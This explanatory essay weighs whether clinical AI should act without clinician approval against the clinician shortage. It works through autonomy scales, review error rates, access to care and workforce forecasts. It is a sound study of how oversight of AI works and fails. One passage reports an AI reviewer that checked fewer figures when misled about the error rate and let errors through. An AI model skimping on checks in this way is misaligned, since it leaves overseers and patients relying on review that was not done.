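# Should clinical AI act without a clinician in the loop? The trade-off against the clinician shortage

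## The question and the terms it uses

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to help diagnose, treat or monitor patients. Some systems read images such as mammograms or photographs of the retina. Others write up consultations, draft replies to patients or recommend a dose. In most cases a clinician (a doctor, nurse, pharmacist or other professional who treats patients) must approve what the software produces before it affects anyone. This arrangement is usually called "clinician in the loop". According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the term comes from engineering, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend the arrangement.

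Health systems also face a clinician shortage, the gap between the clinician time a population needs and the time available. Conference speakers often present AI as the way to close it. In February 2024, Tarun Kapoor, a physician and the chief digital transformation officer of Virtua Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, told MedCity News that the usual arrangement of keeping a clinician in the loop has drawbacks as well as benefits. He doubted that a tool would relieve burnout, the work-related exhaustion and detachment that researchers measure with standard questionnaires, if a clinician had to take part every time someone used it. He argued that hospitals will at some point have to think about "letting automation go almost all the way through" in some workflows, or the shortage will stay unsolved. Society must then decide whether a dangerous lack of clinicians is worse than the risks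 of machines making clinical decisions unsupervised.

Kapoor did not claim to know the answer. He compared the problem with driverless cars, which most people still feared after some 20 years of development because, he thought, society would not accept a mistake by one. He pointed out that clinicians also make mistakes, and repeated the claim that medical errors were the third leading cause of death in the United States before the pandemic. He asked whether you would tolerate an algorithm harming a member of your family if AI had halved those deaths, and how you would get justice.

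Researchers can measure some parts of this argument, such as how long clinicians take to check a machine's work, and they can estimate the size of the shortage. How many machine errors a society should accept in return for more care is a question of values. A trial can only show how many errors come with how much extra care. Kapoor also treated burnout and the shortage as one problem, but a tool that makes the working day less exhausting without shortening it relieves burnout and frees no time to care for more patients.

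Virtua's own public position is more cautious. In SJ Magazine's *Virtua Health*, its chief operating officer, John Matsinger, describes AI as support for clinicians. One of his examples is a system that marks suspicious areas on the screen during a colonoscopy while the gastroenterologist performs the procedure as before.

### In, on and out of the loop

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) sorts clinical AI designs by whether a person reviews the machine's decision before it takes effect, supervises while the machine acts, or does neither. For example, a pharmacy might make a routine request to renew lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, for a patient who has taken it for three years. Software gathers what a careful prescriber would want to see: recent blood pressure readings, the patient's other drugs, the date of the last visit, and blood tests for potassium and kidney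 function, since lisinopril can disturb both.

With a clinician in the loop, the software only drafts the prescription renewal. A doctor opens the draft, looks at the results and signs before the pharmacy dispenses anything.

With a clinician on the loop, the software itself sends the renewal to the pharmacy. A clinician reviews all or a sample of the day's renewals that evening and phones the patient if one was a mistake, but the patient may already have taken a tablet by then. If the clinician samples one renewal in twenty, no clinician sees the other nineteen.

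Autonomous clinical AI is software that makes and carries out a clinical decision with no clinician in the loop, meaning that no clinician is due to review the case. Clinicians would still see some patients, because any sensible design includes escalation, in which the software hands over a case that is outside its limits or for which its confidence is too low. For example, it would send a high potassium result to a doctor.

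Some designs fall between these. Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, an older scheme summarized in *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare*, separates a machine that acts once the user approves (level 5) from one that acts unless the user vetoes within a fixed time (level 6). *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) uses both ideas in its framework for an AI agent managing chronic disease. The agent carries out low-risk operational actions alone when its confidence is high and the patient resembles those it learned from. For standard, guideline-supported increases in medication, it shows the clinician a recommendation and proceeds if the clinician doesn't respond within a set time. When the risk is high or the patient is unusual, it waits for the clinician's decision.

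*From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a report by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) for the American Medical Association, points out that "in the loop" describes a position in a workflow and doesn't guarantee meaningful oversight. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, whose commentary is summarized in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, say a reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. A doctor who approves 80 renewals in ten minutes between appointments is formally in the loop, but probably lacks at least the time to assess them.

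### The step from A2 to A3

Medicine has no standard levels of AI autonomy like those in aviation, according to *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026). In November 2026, Liu and Liu proposed a five-level scale in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. The table uses their names for the levels, and its last column applies each level to the lisinopril request.

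| Level | Name | What happens to the renewal request |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software shows the latest readings and blood tests beside the request. |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The software recommends renewal, and the clinician writes the prescription. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The software prepares the prescription, which goes out once a clinician authorizes it. |
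| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The software renews by itself within fixed limits and escalates everything else. |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The software manages the patient's blood pressure over months, changing doses and the timing of checks as readings come in. |

A level applies to one task and one action in a particular workflow, so the same product could be at A3 for renewing prescriptions and at A1 for new ones. At A2, unlike A1, the software can prepare an order that the clinician releases with a click. The clinician does less, but Liu and Liu still require an authorization that is explicit, informed and specific to the case, a requirement they drop at A3.

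Kapoor's argument is about this last step. At A2 every additional patient takes at least a little clinician time. At A3 the amount depends on how many cases the software escalates and how much checking the hospital chooses to do afterwards, so the number of patients can in principle grow faster than the number of clinicians. The step also removes the last point at which a person could stop a bad prescription before it reached the patient.

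The two vocabularies classify systems differently. Systems with a clinician on the loop or out of the loop belong at A3 or above, because the software acts before anyone has approved the case. The timed veto seems to belong there too, since a clinician who has not answered has not authorized anything. A hospital could therefore describe a timed-veto system as having a clinician in the loop when, by Liu and Liu's definition, the hospital has already delegated the decision.

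Liu and Liu's article is a viewpoint that offers the scale as a way to classify systems. It contains no evidence that delegated renewals are safe. They call greater autonomy optional and accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks.

### Terms for judging performance

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Both terms apply to renewals if the "condition" is a request that someone ought to stop. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive and 50 of them are unsafe. Software with a sensitivity of 90% stops 45 of the 50 and lets 5 through. If its specificity is also 90%, it clears 855 of the 950 safe requests and holds up the other 95. Poor sensitivity puts patients at risk, while poor specificity sends work back to clinicians. Developers can usually raise one and lower the other by changing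 how readily the software flags a case, so neither figure means much alone. DiMe, for instance, credits autonomous screening tools with more than 90% sensitivity for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) and for glaucoma. A clinic also needs the specificity to know how many healthy people such a tool would refer to a specialist.

Studies also measure concordance, the share of cases in which a reviewing clinician agrees with the AI. DiMe reports 92 to 98% concordance between diagnostic radiology systems and specialists. The clinician and the AI can make the same mistake, so high concordance does not guarantee accuracy.

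One reason reviewers might approve an unsafe output is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. For example, a doctor might sign one of the 5 unsafe renewals because the software had passed it. The opposite failure is a wrong override, in which a clinician replaces a correct output with an incorrect one, such as by refusing a safe renewal and leaving the patient without tablets. The approval step protects patients only to the extent that reviewers catch more errors than they add. Deskilling, the loss of a clinician's own ability through reliance on AI, would weaken that protection over the years.

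The comparator is what we judge the AI against: an expert, the average clinician, a clinician using AI, or no care at all. The choice strongly affects how good the AI looks. Software that misses 5 of 50 unsafe renewals does worse than a specialist pharmacist who misses 1, but better than a tired doctor who misses 8. If a patient's blood pressure tablets ran out while the renewal request sat unanswered, the relevant comparison is with untreated high blood pressure.

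### Who holds what

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest body of US doctors, adopted policies in June 2026 that treat AI as an assistive tool and rule it out as an autonomous decision-maker. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that "physicians have to be in the loop." He was answering an essay in the medical journal JAMA by Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues, who expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical workflows by 2030. Whyte also doubted that just performing a diagnostic test counts as practicing medicine, which leaves some room for software that performs one on its own. According to its latest framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), the AMA does not aim to preserve every task that physicians now do.

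The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, has become slightly more open to autonomous AI. In ACP (2024), it wanted AI limited to a supportive role in clinical decisions, though its president thought the technology could help with shortages and burnout. Its position paper of September 2026 still puts physicians' independent judgment first, partly because, according to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), AI cannot be accountable to patients, follow what an individual values over time or form a therapeutic bond. But epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026) reports that the position paper allows autonomous AI if it is rare, is limited to simple, low-risk decisions and always leaves a way to bring in a clinician. Renewing a stable patient's lisinopril might well qualify. The college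 also wants any time that AI saves to go into better visits rather than more patients per doctor, which is a reasonable response to burnout but would do little for people who cannot get an appointment.

Health informatics leaders at NYU Langone Health, a large hospital system in New York, expect to remove the clinician from some routine tasks. NYU already uses an AI assistant in its home blood pressure program, and a person approves each dose change. Devin Mann, its director of digital health innovation, predicts in MedCity News' *We're Close to Clinical AI with No Human in the Loop* that no human will be making those changes in five years. Paul Testa, the chief health informatics officer, sees no reason for a human to make them. He argues that patients now take six to nine months to reach their target blood pressure largely because each small adjustment requires another contact with the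 clinic, even though the steps follow established guidelines and rely on objective home readings. Testa makes a similar case for diabetic retinopathy. He puts the US screening rate at around 15% and thinks fully automating ordering, reading and referral could bring it close to 100%.

Mann also points out that guidelines call for far more counseling on diet and chronic disease than any health system can staff. "We're never going to hire 50,000 dietitians," he said, and AI would fill posts that have always been empty. This is the best reason to think that autonomy could add care instead of replacing it, but it remains a forecast by people who build such systems. More screening also creates more work. In Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, Rajiva Gupta, a physician in India, cites the worry that AI may find more abnormalities that need follow-up, so that individual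 tasks get shorter while the total amount of care grows.

Other writers would grant autonomy one task at a time, on evidence, rather than require approval everywhere or set a date for dropping it. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans, Porter and five co-authors (2025) propose that AI act alone on cases that meet defined criteria and support a clinician on the rest. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) is stricter. The software starts by flagging discrepancies and may propose alternatives once it has proved reliable. Even at the highest level, it may take only limited direct action, in defined uses and under continued supervision. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* describes how a hospital might sort its tasks. Staff break a workflow into separate tasks and rate each by its clinical risk, its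 urgency, how easily someone can verify the output and how much the task depends on knowing the patient. They then raise the level of review where harm would be severe or irreversible, and name who may act and who must supervise.

Clinicians draw a similar line on prescribing, though few support letting AI act alone even in low-risk cases. In the survey behind *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), 23.5% supported letting AI renew low-risk drugs without a clinician's sign-off for patients without complex medical needs, and 14% supported it for complex patients. No more than 5% supported autonomous renewal of high-risk drugs or autonomous new prescriptions of any kind. Unfamiliarity with AI is unlikely to explain the low support, since 86% of respondents already used it in their jobs. Meanwhile, Utah is piloting AI prescribing.

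The evidence needed to justify granting autonomy is hard to get. A hospital that runs software only at A2 learns how the software and its reviewers perform together and how often they agree, but not what would have happened to patients without the reviewers. Nicholson Price, a law professor whose proposals appear in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), for now wants more training and monitoring to help clinicians oversee AI. In the longer term, he urges the FDA and medical organizations to test systems with minimal clinician oversight, because the places that most need such software have few clinicians to supervise it.

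## The argument worked through with numbers

The case for removing the approval step combines three claims: checking uses up the time AI saves, it prevents few errors, and software working alone would reach patients whom clinicians never see. Each claim needs a separate calculation because one can be true where another is false. The examples below are hypothetical and use round numbers, except for figures attributed to a named source.

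### Time

Suppose a task takes a clinician 10 minutes, and checking the AI's work on it takes 8. Having the clinician check every case saves 20% of their time. If the AI acts alone and escalates 30% of cases, which take the clinician 10 minutes each, the clinician spends an average of 3 minutes per case and saves 70%. Ten hours of clinician time would cover 60 cases without AI, 75 if the clinician checks every case, or 200 if the clinician handles only the escalations.

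A more accurate AI doesn't improve on the 20% time saving unless it also makes checking faster. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives this from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that the part of a job a tool can't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If a 10-minute task still needs 8 minutes of checking, it can be done at most 1.25 times as fast, even if the AI never makes a mistake.

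The 8 minutes is an assumption, though, and for some tasks it is far too high. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, clinicians took 18.5 minutes to rewrite a leaflet on jaw disorders and 5.1 minutes to review an AI draft. That saves 72% of their time with a clinician still in the loop, slightly more than the autonomous system saves in the example. A leaflet is quick to check because everything the reviewer has to judge is on the page, but a consultation note is harder. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI scribes (software that writes up consultations), describes clinicians comparing the summary with their memory or a transcript, fixing negations and omissions, and deciding whether each error matters clinically.

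The 70% saving also depends on the assumption that escalated cases take an average amount of time, but good software would escalate the unusual and uncertain ones. If escalated cases take 20 minutes each, the easy cases that the AI keeps must have taken clinicians just under 6 minutes each, and the saving falls to 40%.

| Hypothetical arrangement | Clinician minutes per 100 cases | Saving | Growth in demand that would use up the saving |
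|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | none | none |
| Clinician checks every case for 8 minutes | 800 | 20% | 25% |
| AI acts alone and escalates 30%, at 10 minutes each | 300 | 70% | 233% |
| AI acts alone and escalates 30%, at 20 minutes each | 600 | 40% | 67% |

The last column matters because easier access tends to bring in more patients. If the number of cases doubles, clinicians who check every case spend 1,600 minutes, compared with 1,000 before the clinic had AI. If the AI acts alone, they spend 600 minutes when the escalated cases are average and 1,200 when they are hard. Twice as many people get care in all three scenarios, which helps in a shortage, but in two of them clinicians work longer than they did before AI.

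If a clinician later checks one in twenty of the 70 cases that the AI handled alone, at 8 minutes each, this monitoring adds only 28 minutes of clinician time per 100 cases. Few hospitals could confirm such figures from experience. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and other people working with healthcare AI in the United States, and found that systems sold as autonomous agents run under near-total human oversight in practice.

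Measuring only time can also mislead, because the easiest way to save time on checking is to check less. In one of Lijo's worked examples, a reviewer who believes the AI's error rate is a tenth of the true rate saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking figures in AI-written financial briefs. When told that the error rate was a tenth of the true one, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate. The experiment involved no human reviewers, but a hospital that recorded only time would have rated the reviewer that checked less as the better one.

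### Accuracy

Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *d* the chance that a reviewer corrects an error, and *w* the chance of a wrong override when the AI is correct. The error rate after review is then

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

The first term is the errors that the reviewer lets through, and the second is the wrong overrides. With *d* = 40% and *w* = 1%, the reviewer corrects 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct answers. If the AI makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 200 and adds 95, so the error rate falls from 5% to 3.95%. If the AI makes only 100 errors, the reviewer corrects 40 and adds 99, so the rate rises from 1% to 1.59%. The break-even point is an AI error rate of *e* = *w*/(*d* + *w*), or about 2.4%, below which this reviewer adds more errors than they correct.

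The break-even point depends heavily on *w*. A reviewer who wrongly overrides one correct output in 1,000 instead of one in 100 improves any AI with an error rate above 0.25%. It also depends on *d*, and there is some reason to think 40% is realistic, because in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI's answers to questions on which it had low confidence adopted the wrong ones more often than not. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI alone can beat clinicians using the same AI on complex reasoning tasks. Wrong overrides could help explain this, although such studies cover only a small part of clinical work.

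The formula treats *d* as fixed, but *d* probably falls as the AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of human review in high-stakes fields, points out that inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. If fewer errors make the reviewer less alert and *d* drops to 20%, the break-even error rate nearly doubles, to 4.8%. Escalation also makes checking the remaining cases less useful, because software that hands over the cases it is most likely to get wrong has a lower error rate on the rest.

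Combining this with the first calculation gives the clinician time needed to prevent one error. At a 5% error rate, reviewing 100 cases takes 800 minutes and reduces the net number of errors from 5 to 3.95. That is nearly 13 hours for each error prevented, in which the clinician could have done 76 other tasks. Whether review is worth that time depends on what the error would have done to the patient and on who is waiting for the other tasks.

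Better review also takes longer. Lijo models checking as a search that finds the same proportion of the remaining errors each minute. If the first 8 minutes find 40% of errors, the next 8 find 40% of those left, and finding 80% takes about 25 minutes. A sensible clinician would give up long before then and do the 10-minute task without the AI. Real checking may not follow this curve, but the model suggests that making outputs easier to check would improve review. Showing the blood test behind a recommendation, for example, lets a reviewer find more errors in the same time.

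Counting errors also treats them all as equal. Suppose 10 of the 100 errors in the second example are dangerous, such as renewing lisinopril despite a high potassium result, and the other 90 are trivial. The reviewer catches 9 of the dangerous ones and 31 of the trivial ones, then adds 99 wrong overrides that each delay a safe renewal by a day. The total rises from 100 to 159, but dangerous errors fall from 10 to 1, and most people would keep that reviewer. A reviewer can also do the opposite, catching obvious trivial mistakes and missing subtle dangerous ones.

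To account for severity, we can multiply each side of the balance by the harm involved. If the errors a reviewer corrects are on average ten times as harmful as the wrong overrides, the break-even error rate falls from 2.4% to 0.25%. Severity can also favor the AI. In *Synergistic AI-resident approach achieves superior diagnostic accuracy in tertiary ophthalmic care*, an AI tool caught 76.3% of all retinal disease but 100% of the disease with a high risk of vision loss. Residents (doctors in specialist training) caught 51.9% and 80.5%, respectively.

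### Access

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people have a disease. Clinicians can examine only 600 people, including 30 of the 50, and detect 95% of the cases they see. They find 28.5 cases and miss 21.5, including 20 in people they never examined. An AI that examines all 1,000 with a sensitivity of 87% finds 43.5 cases and misses 6.5. The AI is less sensitive but finds more cases because it examines everyone. This holds whenever clinicians can examine fewer than about 92% of people (87 divided by 95).

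The 87% is close to a real figure. In 2018, the FDA authorized software that detects diabetic retinopathy without a clinician, based on *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, which found a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Developers have since used the same reasoning to justify a less sensitive product. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) adapted that software to a cheaper handheld camera and tested it on 626 people with diabetes. Sensitivity fell to 81.5%. They calculated that the cheaper version would still find more disease across the population if it reached at least 1.07 times as many people, and they expected it to reach many more.

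Their team included people from the companies that make the software and the camera, but it judged diagnoses against an unusually strict standard, based on wide-field photographs and detailed scans of the retina. They cite two studies in which eye specialists doing ordinary examinations detected only 30 to 40% of disease by that standard, so the 95% in the example may overstate clinicians' performance. The AI missed 14 of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, though none of the 14 needed immediate treatment. Human experts reading the same images missed those 14 and 9 more.

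Finding more disease creates more follow-up work. At a specificity of 90%, the AI also sends 95 healthy people for follow-up, so 138.5 people need an appointment and fewer than a third of them have the disease. If clinicians used to spend 10 minutes screening each of their 600 patients, or 100 hours, and referred only the 28.5 with disease, the AI saves those 100 hours but adds 110 follow-up appointments. It saves time overall unless an appointment takes more than about 55 minutes. But it saves screening time and adds work for specialists, so a region with plenty of nurses and one ophthalmologist could end up with a longer queue for treatment.

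Some patients will also never attend follow-up. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, 16 of the 25 (64%) young people flagged by the AI saw an eye clinician within six months. In a Rwandan trial described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, 51.5% of patients attended after immediate AI feedback, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human to grade their images. If 64% of the AI's 43.5 true cases attend, 27.8 get care. This is slightly fewer than the 28.5 whom clinicians found, assuming those patients could start treatment with the clinician who examined them.

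So the AI's advantage can disappear at 60% coverage, but it is large at the coverage many patients have. Abràmoff and colleagues cite insurance claims that put the rate of diabetic eye screening at 15.3%, which supports Testa's figure. Clinicians who reach 15.3% of the 1,000 find about 7 of the 50 cases, a quarter of the number who would get care through the AI even allowing for missed appointments. The access argument is therefore strongest where care is scarcest, provided someone there can treat the people the software finds.

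### Whether clinicians can guarantee safety

The accuracy calculation assumed a mediocre reviewer. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) explains why one should expect mediocre review even from good doctors. In its hypothetical example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the AI's output may lead to unnecessary and harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient, justifying the lack of a biopsy and risking liability for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right. The doctor therefore has reasons to go along with the AI even after noticing its probable error. This means that *d* in the formula depends on the work and legal risk involved in disagreeing with the AI, as well as on the reviewer's skill and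 attention.

*The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* (Yin and Ho, 2026) summarizes the rest of the argument. Clinicians make hundreds of decisions a day while caring for several patients at once, so they cannot check every output closely. Most lack the technical and statistical training to understand how the system reached its answer. Generative AI can also present a factual error in a fluent, plausible explanation. Medical Protection (2025), which defends clinicians in legal cases, questions the assumption that the human is more reliable than the AI, since its own case files contain many human errors.

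None of this shows that software is safe on its own. In the first accuracy example, removing a reviewer who misses 60% of errors would still raise the error rate from 3.95% to 5%. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object to making doctors the final guarantors of safety, which they think shifts responsibility away from developers. They propose governance committees, continuing audits of the algorithms, outputs that clinicians can verify more easily, and a fairer division of accountability. All of these are compatible with keeping a clinician in the loop.

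One could therefore reply that hospitals should fix clinician review before they consider dropping it. The commentary summarized by Duke Health takes this view and gives four conditions for meaningful oversight. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 papers, found that researchers do not treat a human in the loop as a sufficient safeguard by itself. The most common design remedy, proposed in 24 papers, was explainability, which means showing clinicians how the AI reached its output. This may not work very well. According to The Regulatory Review, the law professor Nicholson Price cites research in which clinicians often failed to identify flawed models even with tools that explained the output. Giving reviewers more time would probably help more, but that uses up the time the AI was supposed to save.

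### Price's proposal

Price (2025) argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that the idea of the physician holding final responsibility poorly reflects modern medicine. While clinicians remain in the loop, Price wants hospitals to give them limited and clearly defined roles. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price distinguished kindly explaining a result to a patient from checking its accuracy. A clinician may be excellent at explaining results but poor at checking them, and a hospital that asks only for "oversight" hasn't specified which task it wants done.

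Price's longer-term proposal follows from the access calculation. If a tool does the work of an ophthalmologist but needs one to confirm each answer, Price says, "you just lost the value of the tool." Price wants developers to show how a system performs independently in places with little medical expertise, and experts to audit random samples of its decisions once it is on the market.

In Lijo's model, checking an AI's outputs stops being worthwhile once its error rate falls below a threshold that depends on how much time a missed error wastes. If checking an output takes 5 minutes on average, repairing an error takes 10 and missing one wastes 600, the threshold is 0.85%. To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below 0.85%, someone must audit 352 of its outputs on that kind of task and find no errors. At that confidence level, the number of error-free audits needed is about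 three divided by the acceptable error rate. A health system that will tolerate one serious error in 10,000 renewals therefore needs to audit about 30,000 renewals without finding one.

Auditors can reach these numbers for a common task such as renewing prescriptions, but probably not for a rare one. The audits also need an independent way to determine the right answer. Counting how often clinicians approved the AI's output would measure its agreement with clinicians, and the approval rate would be highest where they checked least. Auditors can run the test without putting patients at risk by judging the AI's unedited drafts while clinicians continue to approve them. That wouldn't show how the system performs in a clinic where nobody corrects a badly taken photograph or an incomplete drug list, so a supervised trial without the approval step would still be needed afterward.

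### One faulty model and many patients

Every copy of a model makes the same mistakes, whereas doctors' mistakes vary. Suppose doctors wrongly renew 2% of prescriptions, scattered among all kinds of patients, and an AI wrongly renews 1%, all for patients who take one particular combination of drugs. The AI halves the errors, but it wrongly renews the prescription of every patient on that combination each time, and going to another clinic that uses the same software doesn't help. Trust the Evidence's *The Government's Obsession with Artificial Intelligence and Tech*, a newsletter critical of British plans to ease staff shortages with AI, says a 99% accurate tool is dangerous if its failures are systematic and hard to predict.

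The Regulatory Review describes one such failure, in which an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays worked well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others because it had learned features of the building and equipment instead of signs of disease. Greater volume adds to the problem. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, a review agency that receives three times as many applications and halves its error rate still ends up with 50% more harmful approvals.

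An approval step is only a partial defense. The hospital still runs the same faulty model, and reviewers who correct 40% of its errors let the other 60% through. Once found, systematic errors are also easier to fix than scattered ones, because a developer can correct a model everywhere at once, which nobody can do for thousands of doctors.

The difficulty is finding errors in time. If a clinician samples one renewal in twenty, an average of 20 patients will have received a given error by the time it first turns up in the sample. If the clinician recognizes it only 40% of the time, the average is 50 patients. These averages are the same for a small clinic and a national service, but the national service reaches them much sooner, perhaps before the day's review has begun. Fifty cases may be tolerable if the error is a late refill, but not if it is an overdose. *Data Governance for Generative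 and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching oversight to the stakes, with monitoring for ordinary cases and prior approval for high-value decisions and vulnerable people. It warns that approval turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high and that people who monitor machines become less vigilant over time, so prior approval is workable only if a hospital reserves it for a small share of cases.

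### A cheaper service for poorer patients

The access argument for autonomous AI is strongest for people who cannot get a doctor, who are usually poor. Rajiva Gupta, writing in the Hindustan Times, says India must avoid AI-only care for those who cannot afford a doctor, and wants clinical tasks automated only after tests on Indian patients. AI may also be less accurate for poor people, because developers often train and test their systems on other populations. According to The Regulatory Review, developers disclosed the racial makeup of their data for fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. *Who's really in the loop?*, a 2026 viewpoint in The Lancet by Abulibdeh and colleagues, argues that healthcare AI can amplify existing inequities at unprecedented scale.

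But Abulibdeh and colleagues don't think human review prevents this, and call it more symbolic than protective. Price adds that rushed care is most common in poorly funded settings, so the approval step already protects richer patients better than poorer ones. Requiring approval everywhere would also prevent clinics that have no specialist from using the software.

Experience with eye screening suggests that autonomous AI can narrow the gap. Johns Hopkins Medicine introduced it at some of its primary care sites in 2020. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* found that annual testing rose by 7.6 percentage points more at those sites than at the others. Among Black patients, it rose by 12.2 points at the AI sites and fell by 0.6 points elsewhere. The sites were not assigned at random, and the gain is much smaller than the jump from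 60% to 100% coverage in the hypothetical example. These patients also belonged to a large health system with its own specialists, so the software gave them a quicker way to reach a doctor, whereas Gupta worries about patients who have no doctor to see at the end of the process.

Inequality can return at the follow-up stage. In the trial of young people with diabetes, the nine who never attended their follow-up appointment were more likely to be Black and to have Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The group was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. A health system that paid for the software but not the appointments would diagnose its poorest patients without treating them.

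## Estimates of the clinician shortage and of clinicians' own errors

The access calculation assumed that clinicians could see only 60% of the people who needed them. Published estimates of the actual shortage vary widely, partly because forecasters disagree about what to count.

WHO's *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes* projects a global shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030, compared with a current workforce of just over 70 million. In 2016, WHO projected a shortage of 18 million, mostly in low- and middle-income countries. By the time of its *Global Strategy on Human Resources for Health* (2022), the figure had fallen to 10 million, but WHO has since raised it because progress slowed. The fall reflects both hiring and better data, so the 2016 projection may have left out some people who were already working.

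The main US forecasts come from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that tracks the health workforce, and the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals. HRSA's *State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025* (2025) projects a shortage of 141,160 full-time physicians in 2038. AAMC's *The Complexities of Physician Supply and Demand* (2024) projects a shortage of 13,500 to 86,000 in 2036. The table adds earlier figures from AHA's *AAMC updates physician shortage projections* (2017), AAMC (2021) and the 2022, 2023 and 2024 editions of HRSA's *Physician Workforce*.

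| Forecaster | Published | Target year | Projected shortage of US physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAMC | 2017 | 2030 | 40,800 to 104,900 |
| AAMC | 2021 | 2034 | 37,800 to 124,000 |
| HRSA | 2022 | 2035 | 81,180 |
| HRSA | 2023 | 2036 | 139,940 |
| AAMC | 2024 | 2036 | 13,500 to 86,000 |
| HRSA | 2024 | 2037 | 187,130 |
| HRSA | 2025 | 2038 | 141,160 |

HRSA's shortage estimate more than doubled in two years and then fell by a quarter in one year. The numbers of doctors and patients don't change that fast, so most of the swing must come from the model's data and assumptions. The AAMC attributes the drop in its own estimate between 2021 and 2024 mainly to a new assumption that training posts for new doctors will keep growing by 1% a year. Without more funding for those posts, it expects a shortage close to the one it projected in 2021. AAMC members would receive much of that funding, which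 is a reason to read the warning with some care.

The AAMC has since replaced its model. Dill (2025), in *Annual Address on the State of the Physician Workforce*, said the old model had underestimated the current shortage, and gave new upper estimates of the 2050 shortage: 155,000 full-time physicians in primary care and 174,000 in specialties. A more optimistic model of primary care, published in May 2026 by the McKinsey Health Institute and West Health, projects that the gap will shrink but last until 2050, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *Could the primary care workforce finally see relief?*

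### How the models work

HRSA (2025) simulates individual doctors and patients. To estimate supply, it starts with the American Medical Association's records of active physicians under 75. It adds newly trained doctors each year (about 34,200 in 2022–23) and removes others based on the ages at which physicians surveyed in 2022 planned to retire. It estimates working hours from age, sex and type of specialty, and counts every 40 hours a week as one full-time physician.

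To estimate demand for physicians, HRSA builds a representative population for each county and projects it to 2038. It predicts how many visits and hospital days those people would use if they sought care as similar people did between 2018 and 2022. It then divides the visits by the number that a full-time physician handled in 2023. Suppose 100 physicians handle 300,000 visits a year, and an older population will make 330,000. Demand rises to 110 physicians, and if only 95 are working by then, the shortage is 15.

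The calculation holds visits per physician at the 2023 level. HRSA's *XIII. HWSM Validation, Strengths and Limitations, and Improvement* (2025) says AI could "profoundly transform health care" and lists it as a source of uncertainty, but the model doesn't estimate its effect. The model also leaves out wages, which would normally rise in a shortage and draw more people into the work. The projections therefore show only how large the gap would be if doctors kept working as they do now. They can't be used to judge whether AI with a clinician in the loop would be enough to close it.

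HRSA also assumes that supply matched demand in 2023 except where someone had measured a shortfall. This leaves out people who had already stopped looking for a doctor. The AAMC Research and Action Institute's *Why Health Workforce Projections Are Worth Doing* distinguishes demand, the care that people seek and someone will pay for, from need, the care required to reach some standard of health. AAMC estimated that the United States was about 37,100 physicians short in 2021. The shortage would have been 117,100 if uninsured people and those outside the suburbs had used care as insured suburban people do, and 202,800 if everyone had used it as insured white suburban people do. Mann's 50,000 unhired dietitians are a need in this sense, so a forecast based on demand would not include them.

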